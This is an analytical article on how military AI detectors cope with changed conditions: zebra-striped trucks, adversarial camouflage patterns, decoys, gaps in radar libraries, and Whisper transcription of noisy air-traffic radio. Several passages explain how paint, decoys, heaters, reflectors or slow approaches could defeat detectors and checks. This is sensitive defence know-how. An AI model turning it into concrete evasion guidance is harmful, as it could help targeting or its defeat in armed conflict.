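The better argument for the paint is that detectors may not have been trained on images of it. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a model learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. Dark green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles would be obvious clues. If the training images don't include the stripes, he said, they would certainly affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution".

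In this case of covariate shift, the stripes leave the truck's outline in place but add many strong edges inside it. A detector usually displays only boxes above some confidence threshold, so the paint can hide a truck by lowering the detector's confidence, without making the truck look like something else. If the threshold is 50 percent and the stripes lower the confidence from 85 to 45 percent, the box disappears. The blotchy suits that Van der Burg and colleagues tested caused a somewhat smaller drop than the one in this example. An engineer could lower the threshold to bring the trucks back, but sheds and hay bales would then trigger more false alarms.

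Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when crews covered the wings of parked bombers with tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tyres on its wings, but she gave no accuracy figures either.

### Patterns designed by computer

A program can design camouflage patterns to defeat a detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) starts with a set of points and a fixed palette of woodland, urban or desert colours. Each area takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces a splinter-like pattern. The paper reports that optimising the positions of the points measurably reduced detections of people by a range of modern detectors.

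*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable patch on the hulls of uncrewed boats. When the patch's designers had full access to the detector, the patch made a small YOLO model miss 6 of 33 boats that it had found without the patch, or 18 percent. A large YOLO model missed 8 of 35, or 23 percent. With so few images, the true rates could plausibly range from about 9 to 34 percent for the small model and 12 to 39 percent for the large one, so the test doesn't show that either size is more vulnerable. Without access to the detector, the designers never got the miss rate above 16.7 percent. The patch never made a detector label a boat as something harmless. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, about as much as the patch did.

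The Russians painting the trucks probably have little or no access to the drones' software. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software, and that a captured VGI-9 won't aim without a PIN code. The Hornet's software comes from an American company and may have different protections. But the stripes cover nearly the whole truck, so they could degrade the model's performance more than a patch would. The boat results make a modest effect plausible, but they don't show how large it would be for the trucks.

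### Reasons to doubt the paint

An operator watching the video can easily recognize a striped truck. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes drone strikes. An Azov officer quoted in Altman's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026) said that the software can identify and attack a target by itself, but that his unit's policy leaves the decision to the operator. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), published in July by Humphreys's own group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, also noted that remote operators still fly battlefield drones.

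The paint could still work earlier in the mission. Newdick thinks its likely purpose is to avoid detection while a drone searches for targets on its own. RFE/RL describes a Hornet operator choosing among objects that the software may have flagged, which could let one person supervise several drones. An operator watching four video feeds has less attention for each, and might never look at a truck that the software failed to flag. But once the operator has selected a truck, the stripes probably do little to protect it. Their strong contrast could even make it easier for a simple tracker to follow.

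The stripes are also a weak defence against thermal cameras. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, quotes Branka Marijan of the research group Project Ploughshares as saying that the paint would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on heat. Engines stay hot under any pattern. White stripes absorb less sunlight than dark ones, so the pattern might show up faintly in a thermal image on a sunny day. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said that the result depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how a drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature.

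The stripes also make trucks much easier for people to spot. Newdick points out that they are useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see them, even through a camera, and that Ukraine could train drones to look for the pattern. Marijan warned that training too aggressively on one pattern could make a drone flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Treating stripes as the sign of a Russian army truck would also be a shortcut that would fail as soon as the army repainted its trucks, and it would become dangerous if civilian drivers copied the stripes in the hope of protection.

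Soldiers and bloggers have mostly dismissed the stripes. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way. The Azov officer said a few days later that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet. Both men have an interest in discouraging the practice. A Russian blogger quoted by France 24 had less reason to belittle it, but he also thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, relays similar doubts from the military news site Defense Express. None of them offered data, and all spoke within about two weeks of the first photographs.

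As of December 2026, there seems to be no published measurement of the stripes' effect. Videos of burning striped trucks show only that drones hit some of them, perhaps with a person choosing the target. A useful test would be to film the same trucks before and after painting, from the same distances and with the drone's own camera, and count misses and false alarms. If the stripes lowered the detection rate from 80 to 60 percent, about 80 independent images each of painted and unpainted trucks would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Ukraine's military may well have done such a test privately.

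### How an opponent differs from the weather

Russian crews can repaint their trucks once a pattern stops working, so Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a brief useful life. Engineers would retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks, the crews would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. Fog doesn't change in response to a better detector, so foggy images collected this winter should still be useful next winter, and a team can estimate the model's future accuracy by averaging over the usual mix of weather.

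Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of plain green trucks, 60 percent of zebra-striped ones and 40 percent of those with swirls. If the three kinds were equally common and, like the weather, unaffected by the model, it would find 63 percent overall. If Russian crews learned which pattern worked best, they would paint swirls on every truck, and the rate would drop to 40 percent. In general, with a_i as the detection rate for pattern i and p_i as its share of all trucks, the two cases are:

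unresponsive conditions: p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃

fully informed opponent: the smallest of a₁, a₂ and a₃

If retraining then raises the detection rate for trucks painted with swirls from 40 to 85 percent, the crews can switch to zebra stripes, which the detector finds 60 percent of the time. The detector gains 45 points on swirls but only 20 against crews who can switch patterns. A fourth pattern with a detection rate of 35 percent would eliminate that gain.

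This calculation overestimates the opponent, because Russian crews can't see the detection rates. They see which trucks come back, and that also depends on the route, the operator and the defences. The Azov officer described nets deep in Russian-held territory and men with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. Crews might lose many trucks before learning that one pattern works better than another. The swirls are weak evidence that the crews have already adapted. RFE/RL suggested that the patterns might be evolving, but Newdick had photographs of both stripes and swirls by 1 June, only days after the first sightings.

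The outcome also depends on how quickly each side can change. If crews introduced a new pattern every 30 days and Ukraine needed 10 days to collect images, retrain the model and load it onto drones, each pattern would work for about a third of the time. Repainting a whole fleet takes time, so drones could photograph the first trucks before crews had finished the rest. CSIS describes a comparable job for Ukraine's network of microphones that listen for drones and missiles. The team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, and then updates all the stations remotely. Collecting enough images of trucks may take longer, because many video frames of one truck add little to a training set.

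Engineers could shorten the wait by painting digital stripes on ordinary truck photographs, much as Stein and colleagues added artificial branches and nets to theirs. They could also use thousands of random patterns at once, so that the model learned to rely less on paint and more on wheels, cabs and cargo beds. A new pattern would then be less likely to cause errors, and Humphreys's cycle might slow down. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to prepare a model for an endless supply of patterns.

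Ukraine's defence ministry already tests its models on some disguises. CSIS reports that its test images for a particular Russian tank include different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets, and that the team keeps these images out of the training set. Such a test can reveal that a model works only on undisguised vehicles, but a model that scores well may do worse once Russian crews try a disguise that the test set lacks.

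## Decoys and vehicles the model has never seen

Stripes don't change a truck's correct label, so engineers can teach a model to find striped trucks by training it on pictures of them. New vehicle types and decoys are harder. A new vehicle type is a novel class, so the model has no correct label for it. A decoy resembles a vehicle the model already knows, but that vehicle's label is wrong for the decoy. Methods that help with new vehicles can therefore fail completely against good decoys.

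### A fixed list of names

A classifier trained to recognize only tanks, trucks and howitzers has no "none of these" option. Given a picture of a tracked mine-clearing robot, it might assign 70 percent to "tank", 20 percent to "howitzer" and 10 percent to "truck", and so label the robot a tank.

A detector can also miss the robot. Many recent detectors give each class a separate score between 0 and 1. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, a detector whose top score is 0.6 for "tank" labels the robot a tank, and one whose top score is 0.3 draws no box. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make the second detector draw a box, but with the wrong label.

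In open-set recognition, a model has to name objects from known classes and reject the rest as "unknown". *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) formally defines the task with K known classes in the training data and an additional class, K + 1, that appears only in use. The simplest method rejects any object whose top probability is low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* points out that this method assumes unknown objects get low probabilities, but some get very high ones.

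OpenMax, which *MVT* (2025) describes as an early method for deep networks, uses distance instead. It averages the network's features over the training images of each class. Suppose 99 percent of the tank images lie within 4 units of the tank average. If the robot's features lie 9 units away, OpenMax moves most of the 70 percent that the network assigned to "tank" to "unknown". Later "open-world" detectors also learn unknown objects as new classes once people have labelled them.

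A strict distance limit also rejects some known vehicles, because the features of a T-72 under snow may lie far from the average for tanks. A good decoy's features lie close to the average for the real vehicle, so an open-set detector accepts it.

### Naming a vehicle from words

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) contrasts methods that only flag an object as unknown with zero-shot detection, which uses knowledge from language to name a class absent from training. Open-vocabulary detectors do this by turning the picture inside each box into a list of numbers, turning each possible name into another list, and choosing the name whose list matches best. If each list had only two numbers, a picture might be (0.8, 0.6), "tank" (0.6, 0.8) and "tractor" (1, 0). Multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results gives 0.96 for "tank" and 0.80 for "tractor", so the detector chooses "tank".

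An operator can add a vehicle to the detector by typing its name, without retraining. But the detector matches the name to the vehicle reliably only if its training data connected similar words with similar shapes. *SDDF* (2026) adds that most research on these detectors has given too little attention to camouflage and partly hidden objects.

Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the approach on military vehicles. In their examples, the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World could not name a tank or a tractor correctly, but it drew good boxes around them when prompted only with "vehicle". Its confidence in unfamiliar objects could be as low as a few hundredths or thousandths, so an ordinary confidence threshold would have hidden those boxes.

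The researchers therefore used YOLO-World only to find objects, and passed a cropped image of each one to a larger model that handles both images and text. The table shows the percentage of the time the models correctly named eight types of military vehicle. The models had to describe each vehicle, then choose from a list of names that also included "novel".

| Model | At 1 km | At 3 to 5 km | Share kept |
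|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 36.4 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 32.8 | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 51.5 | 18.0 | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 17.1 | 35% |
| CLIP | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8% |

GPT-4o and Claude ran in data centres, while Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA have about 4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller models started with lower accuracy and lost a larger share of it with distance, but they also differed in design and training data. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

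The vehicles were also new only to the detector. Pictures of tanks are common on the web, where large models get much of their training data, so the test doesn't show how these models would handle a vehicle that nobody had photographed. The large models' extra knowledge could cause errors too. In simulated rain, GPT-4o called a tank a boat and mentioned the surrounding water in its explanation.

Large models are too slow for many real-time uses, so Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest using them to train smaller ones to recognize new objects. Developers could also generate training pictures of a new vehicle, but Fokkinga and colleagues warn that general image generators make more mistakes with shape, scale and viewpoint when a subject is unlike their training data. If real photographs of the vehicle are available, fine-tuning the generator on a few of them helps.

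### Gaps in a radar library

Radar studies show in more detail what happens when a model is trained on incomplete examples. When Shaya left 10 of 40 vehicle types without training images at the test angle, the networks still had 230 images of each of those 10 types from another angle. Shaya repeated the experiment with smaller gaps between the angles and, for comparison, trained networks with no images of any type at the test angle. The table gives the results as percentages.

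| Gap between the angles | The 10 types, when no type had images at the test angle | The 10 types, when the other 30 had them | Pictures of the 10 given one of the 30 names | Accuracy on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 26.4 | 85.6 |
| 30° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 68.7 | 81.1 |
| 45° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 89.5 | 68.6 |

Adding images of the other 30 types made the networks worse at recognizing the missing 10. Shaya attributes this to a shortcut in which the networks seem to learn that any picture that looks like it was taken from the test angle must show one of the 30 types they saw at that angle. At the 45-degree gap, about 98 percent of the wrong answers were among those 30 types. Average accuracy can hide the problem. At the 30-degree gap, it would be 68 percent over all 40 types, even though the networks correctly identified less than 30 percent of the pictures of the missing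 types.

A network would do even worse on a completely new type of vehicle, since it can't give a name that isn't on its list. Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst when the library has no pictures of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle. That would catch known gaps, but a vehicle missing from the library has no entry to check.

The images come from ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese collection that Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used to test several other changes. The vehicle types were the same in training and testing, so these results measure covariate shift. The table gives accuracy in percent for ConvNeXt, a modern image network, and ResNet-18, an older and smaller one.

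| What differed from training | ConvNeXt | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| Radio band of the radar | 88.4 | 83.1 |
| Steeper downward angle | 43.1 | 33.9 |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21.1 | 14.9 |
| Scene | 16.5 | 16.1 |

The last four tests also used far fewer training images than the first. That probably explains only part of the losses, because the radio-band test had less than half as many images and still produced high scores. ResNet-18 lost slightly more points than ConvNeXt when the angle changed and slightly fewer when the scene changed.

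Older radar results look much better. The 1990s MSTAR collection includes a test on different versions of two Soviet-designed vehicles, the BMP-2 and the T-72, which *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) identifies by serial number. Liu and colleagues report that many algorithms have reached peak performance on it, but also that most public MSTAR images come from one location. Shaya's networks could often identify MSTAR vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, so a high score on a new version of a T-72 may partly reflect ground that the model saw in training.

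### Wooden launchers, tyres and turtle tanks

The best-known decoys of the war in Ukraine were built to fool people. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported on wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. According to the version in the Press Herald, Russian drones filmed the copies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea carrying cruise missiles. The copies fooled whoever interpreted the video, and there is no sign that a learned detector was involved.

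An anonymous Ukrainian official said the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr missiles after a few weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent (2022). Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) reports the same number in the first week and gives estimates of $1 million to $6.5 million per missile, which would total $10 million to $65 million. An American diplomat remarked that Russia had claimed more HIMARS hits than there were launchers in Ukraine. Either decoys or exaggeration could explain the excess claims.

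Both armies also use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS reports that these confuse both target-recognition software and human operators, but does not say how often.

The tyres on Russian bombers were probably meant to confuse a different kind of system, the image-matching seeker, which compares the view from a missile's camera with pictures stored before launch. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* notes that the tyres appeared around the time Ukraine began using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, which reportedly has an infrared seeker. Ukraine had also begun to receive Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which have infrared seekers too.

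A much simplified seeker might store a picture of 100 pixels, 50 of aircraft and 50 of tarmac. The match score is the number of pixels that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by 100. A bomber without tyres on its wings scores 1.0. If tyres make 30 of the aircraft pixels resemble tarmac, 70 pixels agree and 30 disagree, so the score falls to 0.4. A seeker that requires at least 0.6 would reject the bomber. Storing a new picture that includes the tyres would restore the match until the ground crew moved them.

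It is unknown whether this worked. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared signature, but gave no evidence that they do. A year later, the site treated Schuyler Moore's remarks about tyres as official confirmation of their purpose, but her quoted words are about "computer vision models" in general and don't mention missile seekers. She was mainly concerned about speed, saying that if retraining a model takes six months, an enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

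Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, probably to lure imaging seekers away from the real ones. The outlines are flat, so they are more convincing from directly overhead than from the side.

The drones that attacked the bombers in June 2025, during Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, may have used learned models. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that developers used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data, to help the drones hit weak spots. If the museum aircraft had bare wings, tyres on the bombers' wings would have been a covariate shift. But the attackers are believed to have used modified first-person-view drones, which a pilot can steer, so the raid's success isn't evidence that a model worked despite the tyres.

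Newdick describes cages, nets, spikes and the sheds that turn a tank into a "turtle tank" as protection against drones, so they are there mainly to stop explosives. They could still make a tank harder for a model to recognize. A metal shed hides the turret and most of the barrel, and a layer of bristles replaces the tank's edges with hundreds of new ones. In the Dutch camouflage experiment, branches and nets that broke up the outline lowered a detector's score by about 30 points. Nobody seems to have published a comparable score for turtle tanks. A person who has seen one before can recognize the next fairly easily, and a model could probably learn to do so from enough pictures.

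### When decoys become common

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of real vehicles and 60 percent of decoys. The table shows the results for 1,000 objects as the share of decoys rises.

| Share of decoys | Real vehicles flagged | Decoys flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 30 | 97% |
| 50% | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| 80% | 180 | 480 | 27% |

This is prior shift. The detector still flags each kind of object at the same rate as before, so a new test on the old images would show no decline. The number of alarms also gives little warning, because it drops only from 885 to 750 when the share of decoys rises from 5 to 50 percent.

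The ratio of real vehicles to decoys among the alarms can be written as

ratio among alarms = ratio among all objects × (0.9 / 0.6)

Whatever the share of decoys, the detector multiplies the ratio of real vehicles to decoys by 1.5. The ratio among its alarms is therefore 28.5 to 1 when 5 percent of the targets are decoys, up from 19 to 1, but only 1.5 to 1 when vehicles and decoys are equally common. The 97 percent thus came almost entirely from the scarcity of decoys. If retraining reduced the share of decoys the detector flags from 60 to 20 percent, the factor would be 4.5, and 82 percent of alarms would be real even with equal numbers.

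### Can software counter decoys?

CSIS states in its key findings that AI software "counters decoys and camouflage", but later ranks telling real threats from deceptions among the most pressing challenges for target recognition. Both could be true if the software rejects crude decoys but accepts better ones. CSIS says Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models as disguises change. But it gives no figures for how often the software flags decoys or real vehicles, and it describes the AI then in use as limited to basic recognition and tracking. Ukraine's defence ministry has made a similar claim about its newer drones, also without figures.

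An ordinary detector will probably also handle decoys badly. If its training pictures show only real tanks and empty fields, it can reach a low training loss without learning any detail that separates steel from painted fabric. Engineers would have to add pictures of decoys with their own label. The detector might then learn to use seams, sagging barrels or missing track marks, though the enemy could build better decoys without these flaws. A convincing test would report how often the detector flags real vehicles and how often it flags decoys, including types of decoy that were absent from training.

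### Heat, movement, radar and repeated views

Information from outside the ordinary image, such as heat, can help tell vehicles from decoys. Suppose a detector flags 450 of 500 real vehicles and 300 of 500 decoys, so 60 percent of its alarms are real. A heat check that accepts 80 percent of the flagged vehicles and 20 percent of the flagged decoys leaves 360 real alarms and 60 false ones, which raises the share of real alarms to 86 percent. But the system now finds only 72 percent of the real vehicles, down from 90. If the enemy puts heaters in the decoys and 70 percent of the flagged ones pass the check, the share of real alarms falls to 63 percent, and the system still finds only 72 percent of the vehicles.

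According to CSIS, the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D drone measures temperature differences that can show whether a vehicle was recently active. Engine heat is good evidence that a vehicle is not a plain wooden copy, but its absence proves little, because a real launcher that has been parked all day is cold too.

Movement is harder to fake than appearance. *When appearance and motion disagree* tested whether movement could expose a hostile uncrewed boat that looks harmless, the reverse of the decoy problem. The study combined recorded tracks of ordinary boats with simulated attacks at 15 to 20 knots. When the camera had labelled the attacking boat as recreational, a check on speed alone caught 12 percent of direct attacks, while a check on how quickly the boat approached the protected site caught 94 to 95 percent. Many pleasure boats travel at 20 knots, but few head straight for a naval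 base. Together, the checks raised false alarms on 4.9 percent of all harmless tracks and 12.3 percent of recreational ones. An attacker could avoid both checks by approaching slowly, but would then need at least 31 minutes to cover 6 nautical miles.

On land, a vehicle that drives away under its own power is very unlikely to be an inflatable decoy. Standing still is much weaker evidence that a vehicle is a decoy, because real launchers and guns spend long periods parked.

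Radar can help expose decoys because wood and fabric reflect much less of its signal than steel does. If something looks like a tank but returns a weak echo, it may be a decoy. This check doesn't require a network to identify the vehicle, which the radar networks did badly in new scenes. However, metal foil or reflectors can strengthen a decoy's echo, and most small attack drones carry only cameras.

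Watching a site over several days may reveal fresh tracks, deliveries and a crew. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough and decoys would have to imitate a real unit's signature and "pattern of life". Ukrainian Patriot air defence crews already do some of this. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes teams that stay near a decoy, move its fake radar and launchers, and tend to it after a strike so that the Russians believe they hit something real.

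Comparing visits automatically also requires software that can tell whether two pictures show the same vehicle. *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (2026) tested this on two collections of civilian traffic images, leaving some vehicle types out of training. State-of-the-art methods struggled with the unseen types when the pictures were taken from a mix of viewpoints. The same problem would probably arise when a reconnaissance drone returns each day to photograph an unfamiliar launcher. A one-way attack drone makes only one visit, so it cannot make this comparison.

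## Speech recognition on noisy military and air traffic radio

A radio order may last two seconds, and the speaker may not repeat it, so a recognizer may have only one short recording to transcribe. Recognizers that transcribe clear speech almost perfectly do much worse in difficult conditions. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) reports that Whisper Large v2, one of OpenAI's largest recognizers, has a word error rate of 2.7 percent on audiobooks, 19.7 percent on clean but accented speech, 25.5 percent on noisy speech and 36.4 percent in meetings with several speakers. Military radio can combine all of these difficulties and add its own distortions.

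Armies rarely publish their radio traffic, so the most detailed public tests use air traffic control radio. In one test from the Republic of Singapore Air Force, Wee, Wong and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on local recordings (*Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, 2025). The fine-tuned model made few errors on similar recordings but many on air traffic speech from elsewhere, though some of those errors probably come from how numbers are written in the transcripts.

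### How radio changes speech

Whisper analyses sound up to 8,000 hertz, but a voice radio typically passes only about 300 to 3,400. Much of the hiss that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies above that range, so the two sound alike over the air. This is one reason crews spell with words such as "Sierra" and "Foxtrot". Converting a recording to a higher sampling rate doesn't restore the missing frequencies.

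Aircraft radios use amplitude modulation, which carries the voice as changes in the strength of a radio wave. Static also changes the wave's strength, so the receiver plays it along with the voice. Many army radios use frequency modulation or digital coding, which fail in other ways, so results from aviation may not apply to them exactly. Engine noise enters through the microphone, before transmission. Speakers also raise their voices over an engine, which changes the sound of their vowels.

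A loud voice can overload a radio and flatten the peaks of the sound wave, which is called clipping. Wee and colleagues imitated this in some of their training recordings with the function

output = tanh(gain × input)

The tanh function barely changes small inputs, but its output never exceeds 1. With a gain of 3, a soft sound of 0.2 becomes 0.54 and a loud one of 0.8 becomes 0.98, so the loud sound goes from four times as strong as the soft one to less than twice as strong. Flattening the peaks also adds frequencies that were not in the voice.

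The speech itself is also unusual. *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* (Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert, 2026) reports an average of six words per second on air traffic radio, compared with four in natural conversation. Someone who starts talking before the transmit button takes effect loses the first syllable, which is often part of a call sign. Recognizers rely partly on which words usually follow each other, but call signs are hard to predict from ordinary English. In one Dutch test, an untuned Whisper model produced "Telegraph, Skyfinal 25" where a fine-tuned version produced "Hotel Echo X-ray final two five".

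### Singapore's test of Whisper

Wee and colleagues used air traffic recordings in Southeast Asian-accented English from an internal repository. They used 70 percent for training, 15 percent for choosing the best version of each model (validation) and 15 percent for testing. They fine-tuned two of the lighter Whisper models, Small (244 million parameters) and Large v3 Turbo (809 million), because military computers are often short of memory and power. Large v3 Turbo is a pruned version of Large v3, which has 1,550 million parameters.

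The team also tested the models on two public datasets. ATCO2 contains real radio traffic, mostly from European airports, which volunteers picked up with simple antennas. ATCOSIM contains much clearer speech from ten controllers in a simulator in France. The table gives WER in percent, including scores for two models that a team at Delft University of Technology had fine-tuned on ATCO2.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Singapore recordings | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM |
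|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | nothing | 122.6 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Small | ATCO2 (Delft) | 70.4 | 42.5 | 54.3 |
| Small | 37 hours from Singapore | 9.8 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Large v3 Turbo | nothing | 119.7 | 89.9 | 81.7 |
| Large v3 Turbo | 37 hours from Singapore | 11.8 | 51.5 | 41.1 |
| Large v3 | nothing | 93.4 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| Large v3 | ATCO2 (Delft) | 55.3 | 37.6 | 46.3 |

WER can exceed 100 percent because it counts added words as errors but divides by the number of words spoken. If a controller says "hold position" and the transcript reads "thank you for watching this video", two words are wrong and four are extra, so the WER is 300 percent. Wrong and missing words can contribute at most 100 percentage points, so at 122.6 percent the untuned Small model must have added more than 22 words for every 100 spoken. Whisper sometimes produces whole phrases during silence or static, which could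 explain many of the added words.

After fine-tuning, Small got about nine words in ten right on the Singapore recordings, but its WER was more than five times as high on the other two datasets, and Turbo did better on both. Small's two-point lead on the Singapore test recordings may be due to chance, since Turbo was slightly ahead on the validation recordings, with a WER of 11.8 percent against Small's 12.2.

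The 9.8 percent may also be too low for a controller whose voice was not in the training data. Wee and colleagues don't mention keeping each speaker's recordings in only one part of the split. In *Whisper-ATC*, van Doorn, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on ATCOSIM. Their fine-tuned model had a WER of 1.2 percent with a random split, and 3.9 percent when they trained on some controllers and tested on others.

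### Why one team measured 13.5 percent and another 37.6

The Delft team reported a much lower WER on ATCO2 than the Singapore team measured for a Delft model. Van Doorn's master's thesis, *Applying Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition to Air Traffic Control* (2023), reports 13.5 percent, while Wee and colleagues measured 37.6 percent. Differences in the model version, text format or choice of test recordings could account for the gap.

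The 13.5 percent came from a Large v2 model fine-tuned on both ATCO2 and ATCOSIM, while the Singapore team tested a Large v3 model fine-tuned on ATCO2 alone. But the Hugging Face page for the Large v3 model, *whisper-large-v3-atco2-asr*, lists a WER of 17.0 percent, so the difference in versions explains only a few of the 24 points.

Text format can greatly inflate an untuned model's word error rate (WER). Whisper's output includes capitals, punctuation and digits, whereas air traffic transcripts usually spell out every word. Suppose the reference transcript is "lufthansa five zero one descend flight level two eight zero" and the model outputs "Lufthansa 501, descend flight level 280." A simple word-by-word comparison finds seven errors in ten words, one for the capital letter and three for each number, so the WER is 70 percent even though the model recognized everything.

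Normalization removes such differences before scoring. The Delft program lowercases both texts, deletes punctuation and splits numbers into single digits, so both versions of this example become "lufthansa 5 0 1 descend flight level 2 8 0" and the WER is zero. The table shows van Doorn's results for Large v2 before and after normalization. The third dataset is three hours of real traffic from one control tower.

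| Fine-tuned on | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Control tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6 → 29.1 | 79.1 → 18.0 | 78.5 → 32.0 |
| ATCO2 | 19.7 → 17.9 | 48.5 → 15.8 | 40.1 → 26.9 |
| ATCOSIM | 53.5 → 34.3 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 63.7 → 51.7 |
| Control tower | – | – | 26.3 → 15.2 |

On ATCO2 and ATCOSIM, normalization made little difference to the model fine-tuned on the same dataset, probably because the model had already learned that dataset's transcription style. It helped the tower-tuned model much more, lowering its WER on the tower recordings from 26.3 to 15.2 percent. But the ATCO2-tuned model had a WER of only 19.7 percent on ATCO2 even without normalization, so leaving out the normalizer can't explain the 37.6 percent figure.

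(The 13.5 percent also benefited from a prompt, a text that tells Whisper which words to expect, such as the call signs of nearby aircraft. With a prompt, untuned Large v2 improved from 29.1 to 24.0 percent on ATCO2 but worsened from 32.0 to 35.1 on the tower recordings. Someone listening to an enemy's radio might not know the call signs in advance.)

The test recordings are a more likely cause. Van Doorn tested on 113 clips, about 14 minutes of speech, from the free one-hour part of ATCO2. If the Singapore team had used the whole hour, most of the clips would have been in the Delft model's training data, and its score should have been better than 17 percent. But ATCO2 also has a paid part with more than 5,000 hours of speech and machine-made transcripts. According to Wüstenbecker and colleagues, about 30 percent of the words in those transcripts are wrong, so even a perfect recognizer would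 score about 30 percent against them. The Singapore team may have used some of these recordings or formatted the reference transcripts differently. Wee and colleagues don't specify the recordings or the transcript format, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

On ATCOSIM, however, the two teams' results nearly match if we use Delft's scores before normalization. Singapore measured 80.4 percent for untuned Large v3 and 46.3 percent for the ATCO2-tuned model. Delft measured 79.1 and 48.5 percent for the corresponding versions of Large v2, and normalization lowered these to 18.0 and 15.8 percent. The Singapore team therefore probably scored the text without a comparable normalizer.

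If so, the untuned models are much more accurate than they appear in the Singapore table. Normalization removed 59 percent of untuned Large v2's apparent errors on ATCO2 and the tower recordings, and 77 percent on ATCOSIM. Reductions of the same size would lower Large v3's 93.4 percent error rate on the Singapore recordings to between 20 and 40 percent. This is a rough guess, and it would be less reliable for Small. Writing numbers as digits shortens a transcript, so it can't account for all the words Small added.

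The fine-tuned models' loss of accuracy on other datasets may be exaggerated too. When Delft's ATCO2-tuned model was tested on ATCOSIM, two thirds of its apparent errors were differences in transcription style. Singapore's error rates of 51.1 and 41.1 percent on ATCOSIM could include a similar share of style differences. Fine-tuning on the 37 hours clearly helped on local recordings, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from learning the local transcription style.

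### Unfamiliar speech and noise

Even after normalization, fine-tuning on the wrong recordings can make a recognizer worse. When Van Doorn fine-tuned one model on 8.4 hours of clear ATCOSIM speech, its WER on the tower recordings rose from 32.0 to 51.7 percent. Fine-tuning it instead on only 52 minutes of ATCO2, which includes many airports and noisy antennas, lowered the tower WER to 26.9 percent. The variety of the training recordings seems to have mattered more than their total length.

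Van Doorn left some of the noisiest clips out of the tower scores, so ordinary tower traffic is probably harder to transcribe. He also made the reference transcripts by hand-correcting the output of a fine-tuned Delft model, and any mistakes he missed would favour similar models.

Noise causes few of the untuned model's errors on ATCOSIM. The recordings are fairly clear, but the WER was 18.0 percent after normalization. Fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3 percent, or about 4 percent with unfamiliar speakers, so most of the errors came from unfamiliar accents, speed and phrases. On the noisier ATCO2 recordings, fine-tuning reduced the WER from 29.1 to 17.9 percent. Static that covers up words may cause many of the remaining errors, but the model was fine-tuned on only 52 minutes of speech, and more might reduce them further.

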